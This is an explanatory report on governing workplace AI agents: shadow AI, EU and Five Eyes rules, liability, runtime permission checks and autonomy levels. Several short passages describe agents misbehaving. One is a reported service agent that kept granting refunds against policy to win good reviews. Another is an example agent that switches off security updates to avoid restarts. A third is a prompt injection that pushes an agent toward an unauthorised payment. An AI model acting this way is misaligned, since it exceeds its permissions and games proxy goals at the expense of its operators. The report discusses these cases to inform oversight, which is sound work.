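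Some employees certainly keep using AI tools that their employers have banned. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to doing so secretly. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, cited in MSP Channel's *Shining light on your organisation's shadow tools*, 69% of cybersecurity leaders said that staff still used prohibited tools. Neither survey shows how many people would have used the tools without a ban, so a company can't tell from them how much a ban would reduce use. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which a ban barely reduces risk, but that result depends on the modellers' assumptions about how people respond.

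Netskope's data, by contrast, suggest that blocking AI applications can work. The company found that 90% of organisations block some AI applications, ten on average, and it calls these blocks "very effective" because the number of applications in use has grown so little. Netskope sells blocking software, and it would not detect AI use on an employee's own phone. Still, a company can enforce a block on ten particular applications more easily than a ban on all AI, because staff can switch to another tool that does the same job.

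The best evidence that approved alternatives help also comes from Netskope. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports Netskope's figures for October 2024 to October 2025. The share of generative AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. But the number of users in the average organisation tripled, so if 78 of 100 users had personal accounts at the start, about 141 of 300 had them a year later. This rough calculation treats averages across many organisations as if they described one. It suggests that most of the growth was in managed accounts, but that the number of people using personal accounts still rose by about 80%. The two trends happened together, but no experiment shows that one caused the other.

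An approved tool has to be good enough to replace the unapproved one. The share of people who switched between personal and managed accounts grew from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that company versions still lack convenience or features people want. The NCSC gives a similar explanation and also points to unclear or overly restrictive policies, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'*. Even when a company approves a product, people may not use it through the company account. In BlackFog's survey, around 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved, as Milburn (2026) reported in *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*.

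### When it is reasonable to wait

Some delay in writing rules is sensible, because a company that doesn't yet understand how people will use a tool can easily forbid the wrong thing. Samsung banned chatbots in 2023 largely because outside servers kept the data. Gordon reported that the week before, OpenAI had said it would by default stop using business subscribers' conversations to train its models, which met part of the concern. A rule about which accounts and data staff could use would have lasted better than a ban on chatbots.

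A company also cannot know in advance whether a tool will be worth the cost of governing it. Canale and Soulis cite a randomised trial in which AI assistance made experienced programmers 19% slower, and an earlier experiment in which it made programmers about 56% faster on a well-defined task. Both studies used older tools, but results so far apart are a good reason to try a tool before writing a detailed policy for it. The Australian regulator ASIC similarly judged that firms with very little AI did not yet need AI-specific rules.

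This defence holds when mistakes do little harm and the company can undo them. A team that tests an agent on a copy of its records, or has it summarise public documents, can delete a bad result. The defence fails for payments, messages to customers and decisions about who gets a loan or a job. It also fails for some uses that look harmless because they change no records and move no money. Samsung, for example, could not be sure of getting back the text of a meeting that had been pasted into a chatbot. Even a mistake that is easy to correct takes much more work to fix once an agent has repeated it in 10,000 records.

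Waiting to write rules is also useful only if the company learns something in the meantime. A company that can't tell whether its staff use unapproved AI learns little that would help it write better rules. And some rules can come before a company knows how people will use an agent. It can list the agent, name someone who can switch it off and set a date for its access to expire.

In June 2026, Samsung reversed the ban it had called temporary, and it did some of this in the right order. Its consumer-device division tested AI services with about 2,500 employees before giving staff ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. But Samsung was still planning its detailed policies for different roles when it announced the launch. Launching first is easy to defend for drafting and translation, but harder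 for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which Samsung was also rolling out. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) advertises that employees outside technical teams can use Codex to build internal tools and automated workflows. Such a workflow could change records that a whole department relies on.

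## Why standards and law came late, and who answers for an agent

A company that wanted rules for its AI agents in late 2024 had little to copy. General AI frameworks existed, but the main documents about agents came out more than a year later, and few of them are legally binding. Laws are binding, but standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them, and guidance from government agencies is only advice.

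### The dates side by side

The table counts calendar months from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and from Salesforce's general release of Agentforce, its platform for building business agents, in October 2024. Workplace agents have no single release date, since vendors launched them or added agentic features throughout 2024 and 2025, but October 2024 is a reasonable starting point.

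| Document | Date | Force | Months after ChatGPT | Months after Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | January 2023 | Voluntary framework | 2 | 21 before |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation | December 2023 | Voluntary standard | 13 | 10 before |
| EU AI Act | July 2024 | Law | 20 | 3 before |
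| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from the security nonprofit OWASP | December 2025 | Voluntary list of risks | 37 | 14 |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | January 2026 | Guidance | 38 | 15 |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme to develop standards | 39 | 16 |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the "Five Eyes" guidance | May 2026 | Guidance | 42 | 19 |

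NIST released its framework so soon after ChatGPT because it had almost finished the work beforehand. Congress had ordered the framework in a law that took effect at the start of 2021. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. These categories are general enough to fit agents, but the framework doesn't specify which tool calls a company should block.

The documents about agents took 14 to 19 months, which is quick for public bodies. Singapore could extend a framework it first issued in 2019, and OWASP's document did not have to pass a legislature. The NIST entry is only the start of a programme. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) takes the programme's launch as a sign that standards for agents are still unfinished.

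### How the AI Act came to take 80 months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The Act's duties for many high-risk uses now apply from December 2027, 80 months after the proposal. Negotiation took 39 of those months, the original phase-in period accounted for 25, and a postponement in 2026 added the other 16.

Some of the negotiation improved the law. A faster law might have left out general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

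The phase-in gave companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to settle the technical detail. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI, due by April 2025. The two European standards bodies missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. The others are still in development.

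The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It published only a draft, in May, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

With most of the standards missing, the EU changed the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Its preamble gives late standards and late national authorities as reasons. The main dates are now:

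- 2 February 2025: bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI
- 2 December 2027: duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

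Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gained the EU time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. Without it, though, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. The drawback is that agents keep changing. At METR's doubling rate, the length of task they can handle would grow about 22-fold during the 16 extra months.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent's exemption may depend largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

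### What the deployer of a high-risk agent must do

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the provider that built it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. For example, a retailer that uses an agent to rank job applicants is the deployer of a high-risk system.

Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the provider's instructions for using the agent and to assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. A junior recruiter who sees the rankings but may not overrule them would lack the required authority. The article does not require anyone to approve each action, so the retailer could comply while running the agent in autonomous mode if the overseers were able to step in.

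The retailer must also monitor the agent. If the retailer has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. A ranking that consistently marked down older applicants could be such a reason. After a serious incident, the retailer must inform the provider first and then the authorities.

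The retailer must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor hosts the agent and holds the logs, the retailer may have little to keep, so its contract should give it access to them. The retailer must also tell workers' representatives and affected staff before it uses such a system at work, and tell applicants that the system helps make decisions about them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies.

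### Why most business agents fall outside those duties

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. To count as an AI system, software must infer from its input how to produce an output, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), so an office automation script that only follows fixed steps would not qualify.

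Few duties apply to a system just because it is AI, and the heavier ones depend on its use. Most AI systems pose "limited to no risk", according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The agent that closed the Meridian deal updated a sales record and sent two internal emails, and neither task is on the high-risk list. If the same company set up the same software to shortlist job applicants, the high-risk duties would apply. The company might also take on the provider's heavier duties under Article 25, because it had changed the system's purpose.

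General-purpose office agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, a product marketed as suitable for almost anything can count as intended for high-risk uses if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this classification if the marketing promotes such uses. The draft is not binding, but if the Commission keeps this approach, the Act's high-risk rules could cover many more office products.

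For an ordinary agent, the Act mainly requires the provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must come at the start of the first interaction, and agents that communicate only with other machines are exempt, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. Companies once had to ensure that their employees understood AI well enough. Since the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

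Other laws still apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cyber security and product liability rules among those agent providers must follow alongside the Act. An agent that leaks customers' data can break data protection law whether or not it is high-risk.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Some of the strictest advice on agents comes from security agencies, and companies are free to ignore it. Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Their five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

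- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, like a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration: software checks an agent's permission once, at start-up, and goes on relying on the answer after conditions change.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. One with the task of keeping a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
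- Structure: a fault spreads through connected agents and tools. Agents may keep replanning and passing a task between them until the system runs short of capacity.
- Accountability: several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the scattered logs do not show which of them caused it.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or needs doing at all.

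Many companies go much further. Of the 1,100 security decision-makers in the survey that Zorz describes, roughly three in ten would let an agent investigate a security incident or change a production environment (the live systems a business runs on) without anyone checking its work. Some of them may never have done so. But many organisations in the EY and Oxford Economics survey already let agents make or approve material business decisions, which are not low-risk. Only a quarter of the security decision-makers chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other option.

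The agencies seem to expect exceptions. They recommend that high-stakes actions require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents, which would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. They also note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Read strictly, their low-risk rule might exclude even the Meridian agent, which reads customer records and an inbox. The rule makes more sense as a starting point for a company that has no evidence yet about its agent, especially since they also recommend extending an agent's access in phases. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises their conclusion in similar terms: until standards and testing mature, companies should expect surprises from agents and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

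### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The best-known ruling on who answers for an agent concerns a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, which was explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

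British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

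*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. If anything, a company would find it harder to disown an agent that issues a refund or places an order in its name. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The harder cases will probably involve outsiders who trick an agent into a deal they know the company never intended.

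The tribunal's test of reasonable care could also give voluntary documents some legal weight. A customer who suffers a loss through an agent with unrestricted access could cite the Five Eyes guidance, and the company would need to explain why it ignored it, though a court would not have to treat the guidance as the standard of care.

When an agent causes harm, a customer can usually seek compensation first from the company it dealt with. That company may be able to recover the money from its vendor under their contract, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product for which its maker can be liable. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, therefore goes too far in saying that "the vendor is never the answer" (quoted by Zorz).

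Financial regulators go further and require firms to name responsible people. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has imposed similar duties on banks since March 2024 and on insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. According to Nandakumara, regulators in both countries expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. These duties apply without a special rule for agents. If a bank's agent approves loans, the executive in charge of lending is already responsible for that business.

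Naming someone as responsible for an agent does not ensure that anyone decided how much it may do. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" at financial firms, where staff introduce an agent to support decisions and then gradually relax its approval requirements. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system but only the controls of a pilot project. Because several teams share ownership, none can reconstruct who authorised a decision when a customer challenges it. The responsible executive would struggle to show that anyone had taken reasonable steps.

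American bank regulators have left banks to decide how to govern generative and agentic AI. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk, but Joshi and colleagues report that a footnote excludes these systems. Each bank is still responsible for governing them.

### From a written objective to a control that software enforces

Standards usually define what a company must control, but not how. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes the objective "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A company could copy that objective into a policy, and truthfully report in a survey that it has a policy, without changing its agent.

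Suppose the company has an agent that pays suppliers. Somebody must first decide what "unauthorised" means for this agent. The finance director might let it pay up to $20,000 on its own and require the treasury department's approval above that. An engineer then rewrites the decision as rules that software can test at the moment of payment:

- permit a payment of $20,000 or less
- permit a larger payment if the request carries an approval issued by the treasury
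- deny everything else

The company then places the check between the agent and the payment system. In a prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, software intercepts each tool call, identifies the requester, the action and the resource, and looks up the rules. If no rule applies or the check fails, it denies the request. The language model has no part in the decision. A prompt injection could make the agent request a $90,000 payment, but the software would block it unless the treasury had approved it. In early measurements, each check took less than a hundredth of a second.

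The software also records which rule applied and which version of the policy was in force. Raising the limit to $50,000 therefore leaves a record, which makes authority creep easier to detect if the company restricts who can edit the rules.

Some duties arise only after an action. For example, a company may let an agent install software on condition that it notifies the head of security afterwards. The prototype can register that duty, set a deadline and alert somebody if the deadline passes, but it cannot guarantee that the agent sends the notice. It also only simulates verifying that an approval is genuine.

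Even a perfect check enforces only the rules someone wrote down. Under the three rules above, the agent could pay a $60,000 invoice in four instalments of $15,000 without approval, unless the company added a limit on the total for each supplier. It could also pay $15,000 to a fraudster whose details looked like a supplier's.

The duties in Article 26 also differ in how easily they can be automated. Software can be set to keep logs for six months, and a switch can suspend an agent. Competent oversight is harder to automate, because software can confirm that the right person approved a payment but not that the person understood it.

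## What assisted, supervised and autonomous operation mean

Whether anyone has to approve a payment depends on the mode in which the company runs its agent. The mode is usually clear from who starts an action, who can stop it before it takes effect, and who learns of it afterwards.

In assisted mode, a person starts the action and carries it out, so they know what happened. The AI's draft has no effect until the person acts on it. In supervised mode, the agent starts the action by requesting a tool call, but software holds any consequential request until a person approves it or a plan that includes it. Somebody therefore knows about a consequential action before it happens. In autonomous mode, the request goes through unless a software rule blocks it, and people find out later from a log, an alert or a customer's complaint.

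Supervised and autonomous agents can usefully be told apart by whether they wait when the person watching them is away. A supervised agent waits for that person to come back, while an autonomous one carries on, even if someone watching it closely may manage to stop it in time. By this test, a system that holds every payment for ten minutes so that a clerk can cancel it is still autonomous, because the payment goes through if the clerk does nothing. It is still safer than a system that pays at once.

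The same agent can run in different modes for different actions. It might look up orders on its own but need approval to issue refunds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to combine approval, live monitoring and review in batches, and to match them to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Calling an agent "supervised" is therefore not very informative unless the company also lists the actions that need approval.

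### A refund in each mode

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (2026), lists processing refunds as one way a business might use agents. Suppose an online shop refunds any purchase within 30 days, and faulty goods within a year. On day 40, a customer writes that a $90 kettle has stopped working.

In assisted mode, the AI finds the order and drafts a reply with a recommendation. A clerk reads the customer's message, decides, and enters any refund in the payment system. The clerk may follow bad advice. For example, if the AI applies the 30-day rule but overlooks the rule for faulty goods, the clerk may send the refusal it drafted. The clerk therefore needs to see the order and the policy next to the draft, with enough time to read them. The AI needs only permission to read records, so it cannot move money.

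In supervised mode, the agent prepares both the refund and the message, and the clerk approves or rejects them. The clerk can therefore approve a payment without understanding it. If the same customer also bought a $900 espresso machine, the agent might pick that order by mistake. A clerk who had to type in $900 for a kettle would probably notice, but one who sees "refund, faulty goods" may approve it without checking. This mode needs a gate between the agent and the payment system that the agent cannot bypass. The gate should show the item, the amount and the reason, and an approval should cover only that exact request, so the agent cannot change the amount afterwards.

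In autonomous mode, the customer's email starts the agent, which decides whether to give a refund and pays it. People set the limits beforehand, take the cases the agent passes on and review its work later. The agent can repeat a mistake with many customers before anybody notices. If it pays 400 refunds a day, averaging $60, and 3% of them break the policy, it makes 12 wrong refunds a day, worth $720. If nobody checks for three weeks, the shop will have paid out about $15,000 in error.

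Spending limits alone would not catch this. The agent normally pays out $24,000 a day, so the shop would have to set any daily limit too high for an extra $720 to trigger it. A limit protects the shop from a sudden surge in payments, but somebody has to check individual refunds to find small, steady losses. A clerk who checks 20 random refunds a day has a 46% chance of seeing at least one incorrect refund on the first day and a 95% chance within five days, provided that they recognise the error. The shop also needs a way to stop the agent once the clerk finds the problem.

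Something like this has reportedly happened. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who talked a service agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review. The agent then approved other refunds against company policy. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, traces the story to IBM via CNBC and adds that the behaviour ran for weeks because the agent was pursuing more good reviews. Neither account names the company, so the details are hard to verify. Such a problem could last because customers who receive money they aren't owed have little reason to complain.

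Wrongful refusals are more likely to come to light, and they can be more serious. The Competition and Markets Authority says a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. That would include refusing a refund the customer is legally entitled to.

### Five roles for the user

Researchers have divided the same range more finely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. Their example is a request for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

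- Operator: the user plans the work and does the searching. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- Collaborator: the two divide the work. The agent might read reports while the user analyses data, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences along the way. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over.
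- Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or has reached a consequential step. It might ask for a password, or for confirmation of the report's format.
- Observer: the agent delivers the finished report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, and nothing else.

A user acting as an operator works in assisted mode, and one acting as a consultant supervises the agent by reviewing its plan. Collaboration is partly assisted and partly supervised, because the user does some of the work with the AI's help and the agent does the rest under a plan the user has edited.

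Whether the approver level counts as supervised or autonomous depends on which steps need approval. Users at this level can choose those steps in advance, so if a user asks to approve only logins, the agent could pay refunds autonomously. The observer level is stricter than autonomous mode, in which people still handle exceptions. If the shop's agent paid refunds of up to $100 and passed larger ones to a clerk, it would be autonomous for the smaller refunds and supervised for the larger ones.

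The "user" in this scheme can also be another AI agent. If a second agent approved every refund, the first would still have an approver in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's sense, but the shop would be running both agents in autonomous mode because no person would be approving anything.

### The scales that companies use

Three scales from 2026 are meant for companies that deploy agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents the Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, developed at ExxonMobil. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes five levels of readiness for deployment. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) sketches six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers the sketch as a starting point for discussion.

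| Mode | Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Zheng and colleagues | Sure | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Operator; collaborator, for the user's share | A1 "hands on"; A2 "instructions on" | 1 Assisted | 0 No autonomy |
| Supervised | Collaborator, for the agent's share; consultant; approver, if every consequential action needs approval | A3 "eyes on", where a person approves | 2 Supervised | 1 Assisted; 2 Supervised |
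| Autonomous | Approver, if some do not; observer | A3, where reversible actions go ahead unapproved; A4 "mind on"; A5 "mind off" | 3 Controlled; 4 Assured | 3 Conditional; 4 High autonomy; 5 Full autonomy |

The same words mean different things on these scales. Sure uses "assisted" for an agent that cannot act at all, while Reavis uses it for one that carries out every action a person approves. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) uses "supervised autonomy" for agents that carry out limited tasks independently, under human review. A buyer whose contract promises a "supervised" agent could therefore get one that waits for approval or one that acts without it.

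The top levels of the ExxonMobil scale and CAGE-1 also measure different things. An agent gains authority when it moves from A4, where people set its goals and constraints, to A5, where they set only the policies within which it makes its own decisions. Moving from "controlled" to "assured" in CAGE-1 mainly adds proof, such as continuous monitoring and records good enough to replay a decision, so an agent with very little authority could be "assured" while one at A5 might have no such records. CAGE-1 also has a level 0, for agents in a test environment without access to live systems, which limits where the agent runs without specifying who approves its actions.

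A3 is the hardest level to place. Zheng and colleagues require human approval at A3 unless an action is reversible or the company has another way to limit the damage. An agent that updates delivery addresses without asking and one that asks before every update could therefore both be at A3, although a person could catch a wrong address before the update only if the agent asks. CAGE-1 is clearer because its supervised agents always need approval before they act.

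There is little evidence yet on how well any of these scales works. Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, and Sure's cases are invented illustrations. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, and Sure advises most companies to begin with assisted and supervised agents. Reavis considers fully autonomous agents, which set their own goals, unsuitable for any company today.

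### Capability, permission and use

The shop's agent might judge $5,000 refunds correctly in tests, while the shop permits it to pay refunds of up to $100 and the clerks, who don't trust it, use it only to look up orders. The agent's ability, its permission and the clerks' use of it can each change without the others.

Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5 before they decide what to permit. One of their two ExxonMobil systems finds gaps in drilling sensor data, works out the cause and starts jobs to reload the missing data. They rate it at C4, which would allow A4 operation, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised reload can corrupt other data. The second system advises engineers on oil wells. It could carry out tasks itself, but ExxonMobil limits it to advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the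 well, and the company often has no independent way to check the system's answers.

Much of the research literature blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task on which it still succeeds often enough, which is a measure of capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Even the test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose mixes the two. It starts the agent without help and adds user involvement until the agent passes, then assigns a higher level to agents that needed less help. An unreliable agent that never consulted anyone would fail the first round and get a low level, even though it would act entirely alone if a company deployed it.

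Researchers disagree about whether low capability should limit permission. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling, so a C2 agent can have at most A2. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think a weak agent can safely run alone if its task is simple and well defined. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but processes figures in the background all day without supervision. The ceiling makes sense for open-ended work, but applied strictly, it would also rule out simple unattended automation. Zheng and colleagues themselves allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope.

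Permission can also mean either what a policy allows or what an agent's account can technically do. A policy may allow an agent to change only test systems even though its account can reach the live ones. Reavis calls such a policy meaningless unless a technical control enforces it.

How much an agent does on its own depends on the user as well as the product. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent took an average of about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Some of the difference may come from the tasks experts choose, but a smaller difference remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work.

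### Where 30 products sit

Staufer and colleagues rated the 30 agents in their index on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, where the user is an operator, collaborator or consultant. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. The business platforms had two ratings, because people are much more closely involved in building an agent on them than in running it.

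HubSpot's Breeze shows how this happens. An employee builds an agent by filling in a template and choosing its tools and triggers, which puts the design work at levels 1 to 3. Every action needs approval by default, but the employee can choose which ones do. Once finished, the agent can start automatically when the company's data changes and run in the background without approval, which is level 5. Agents built on six other platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, also run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

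On such a platform, an employee can build an agent in an afternoon and leave it running for months, and the answers to the three questions differ between the two stages. During the build, the employee starts and checks everything. Once the agent is running, a database change starts each action, and only the rules set during the build can stop it before it takes effect. Who learns of the action afterwards depends on what the company set up. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Breeze's agents work mainly inside the company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do.

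The index describes what products make possible, and customers may use them more cautiously. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and messages from developers, without testing the products. For the platforms, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. They also left out anything below level 2. The index therefore can't show what share of workplace AI is autonomous.

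A Breeze agent that updates customer records in the background is at level 5 for that one job. This may be consistent with the statement in *Defining AI Agents* that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, because one definition of full autonomy the paper cites is a system that performs *all* tasks without oversight or control.

### How people use one programming agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people use agents. By default, Claude Code then required users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

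More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between when Claude starts and when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt.

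Part of the pattern may exist because the experienced users were heavy users who trusted the agent more from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

The interruptions are also weaker evidence of oversight than they first appear. The Decoder interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and even they let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone.

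Even an attentive user may miss an important error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents. They ran tests and reviewed the results, but when a defect caused no visible failure, they did not run the check that would have revealed it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An interruption shows that a user was paying attention, but gives little indication of what they would have missed.

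Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic attributes partly to a rapid increase in users.

The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

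Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls from agents its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was probably lower on complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

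The February figures are for an older version of Claude Code. An automated check has since replaced most approval requests for new sessions on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

### Too little autonomy or too much

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It noted that the longest turns had lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually using abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but in practice hardly any turns lasted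 even 45 minutes.

The last comparison, between METR's estimate and the length of Claude Code's turns, is the weakest. An agent may finish a task that takes a person five hours in far less time, so short turns do not prove that users are holding it back. METR's estimate also assumes a 50% success rate. A programmer can accept that rate if tests will catch the failures, but a shop is unlikely to let an agent issue refunds with it. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. It also sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it do more, though the results from its own staff are harder to dismiss for that reason.

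Security companies, by contrast, complain that AI systems have too much access. In a survey for Teleport, which sells identity and access software, 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege.

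Those rates must include suspected incidents. If 70% of organisations had over-privileged AI and 76% of these had an incident, the affected organisations alone make up 53% of the sample, but only 35% of respondents confirmed an incident and another 24% suspected one. The sample was small, at 205 leaders according to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat*. Wider use of AI may also lead companies both to give it broader access and to have more incidents.

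The surveys give more convincing evidence that companies misjudge the access they have given. In Teleport's study, the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones, a difference the study did not explain (InfoQ, 2026). *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a separate survey of 202 leaders, sponsored by another security vendor, in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced least privilege.

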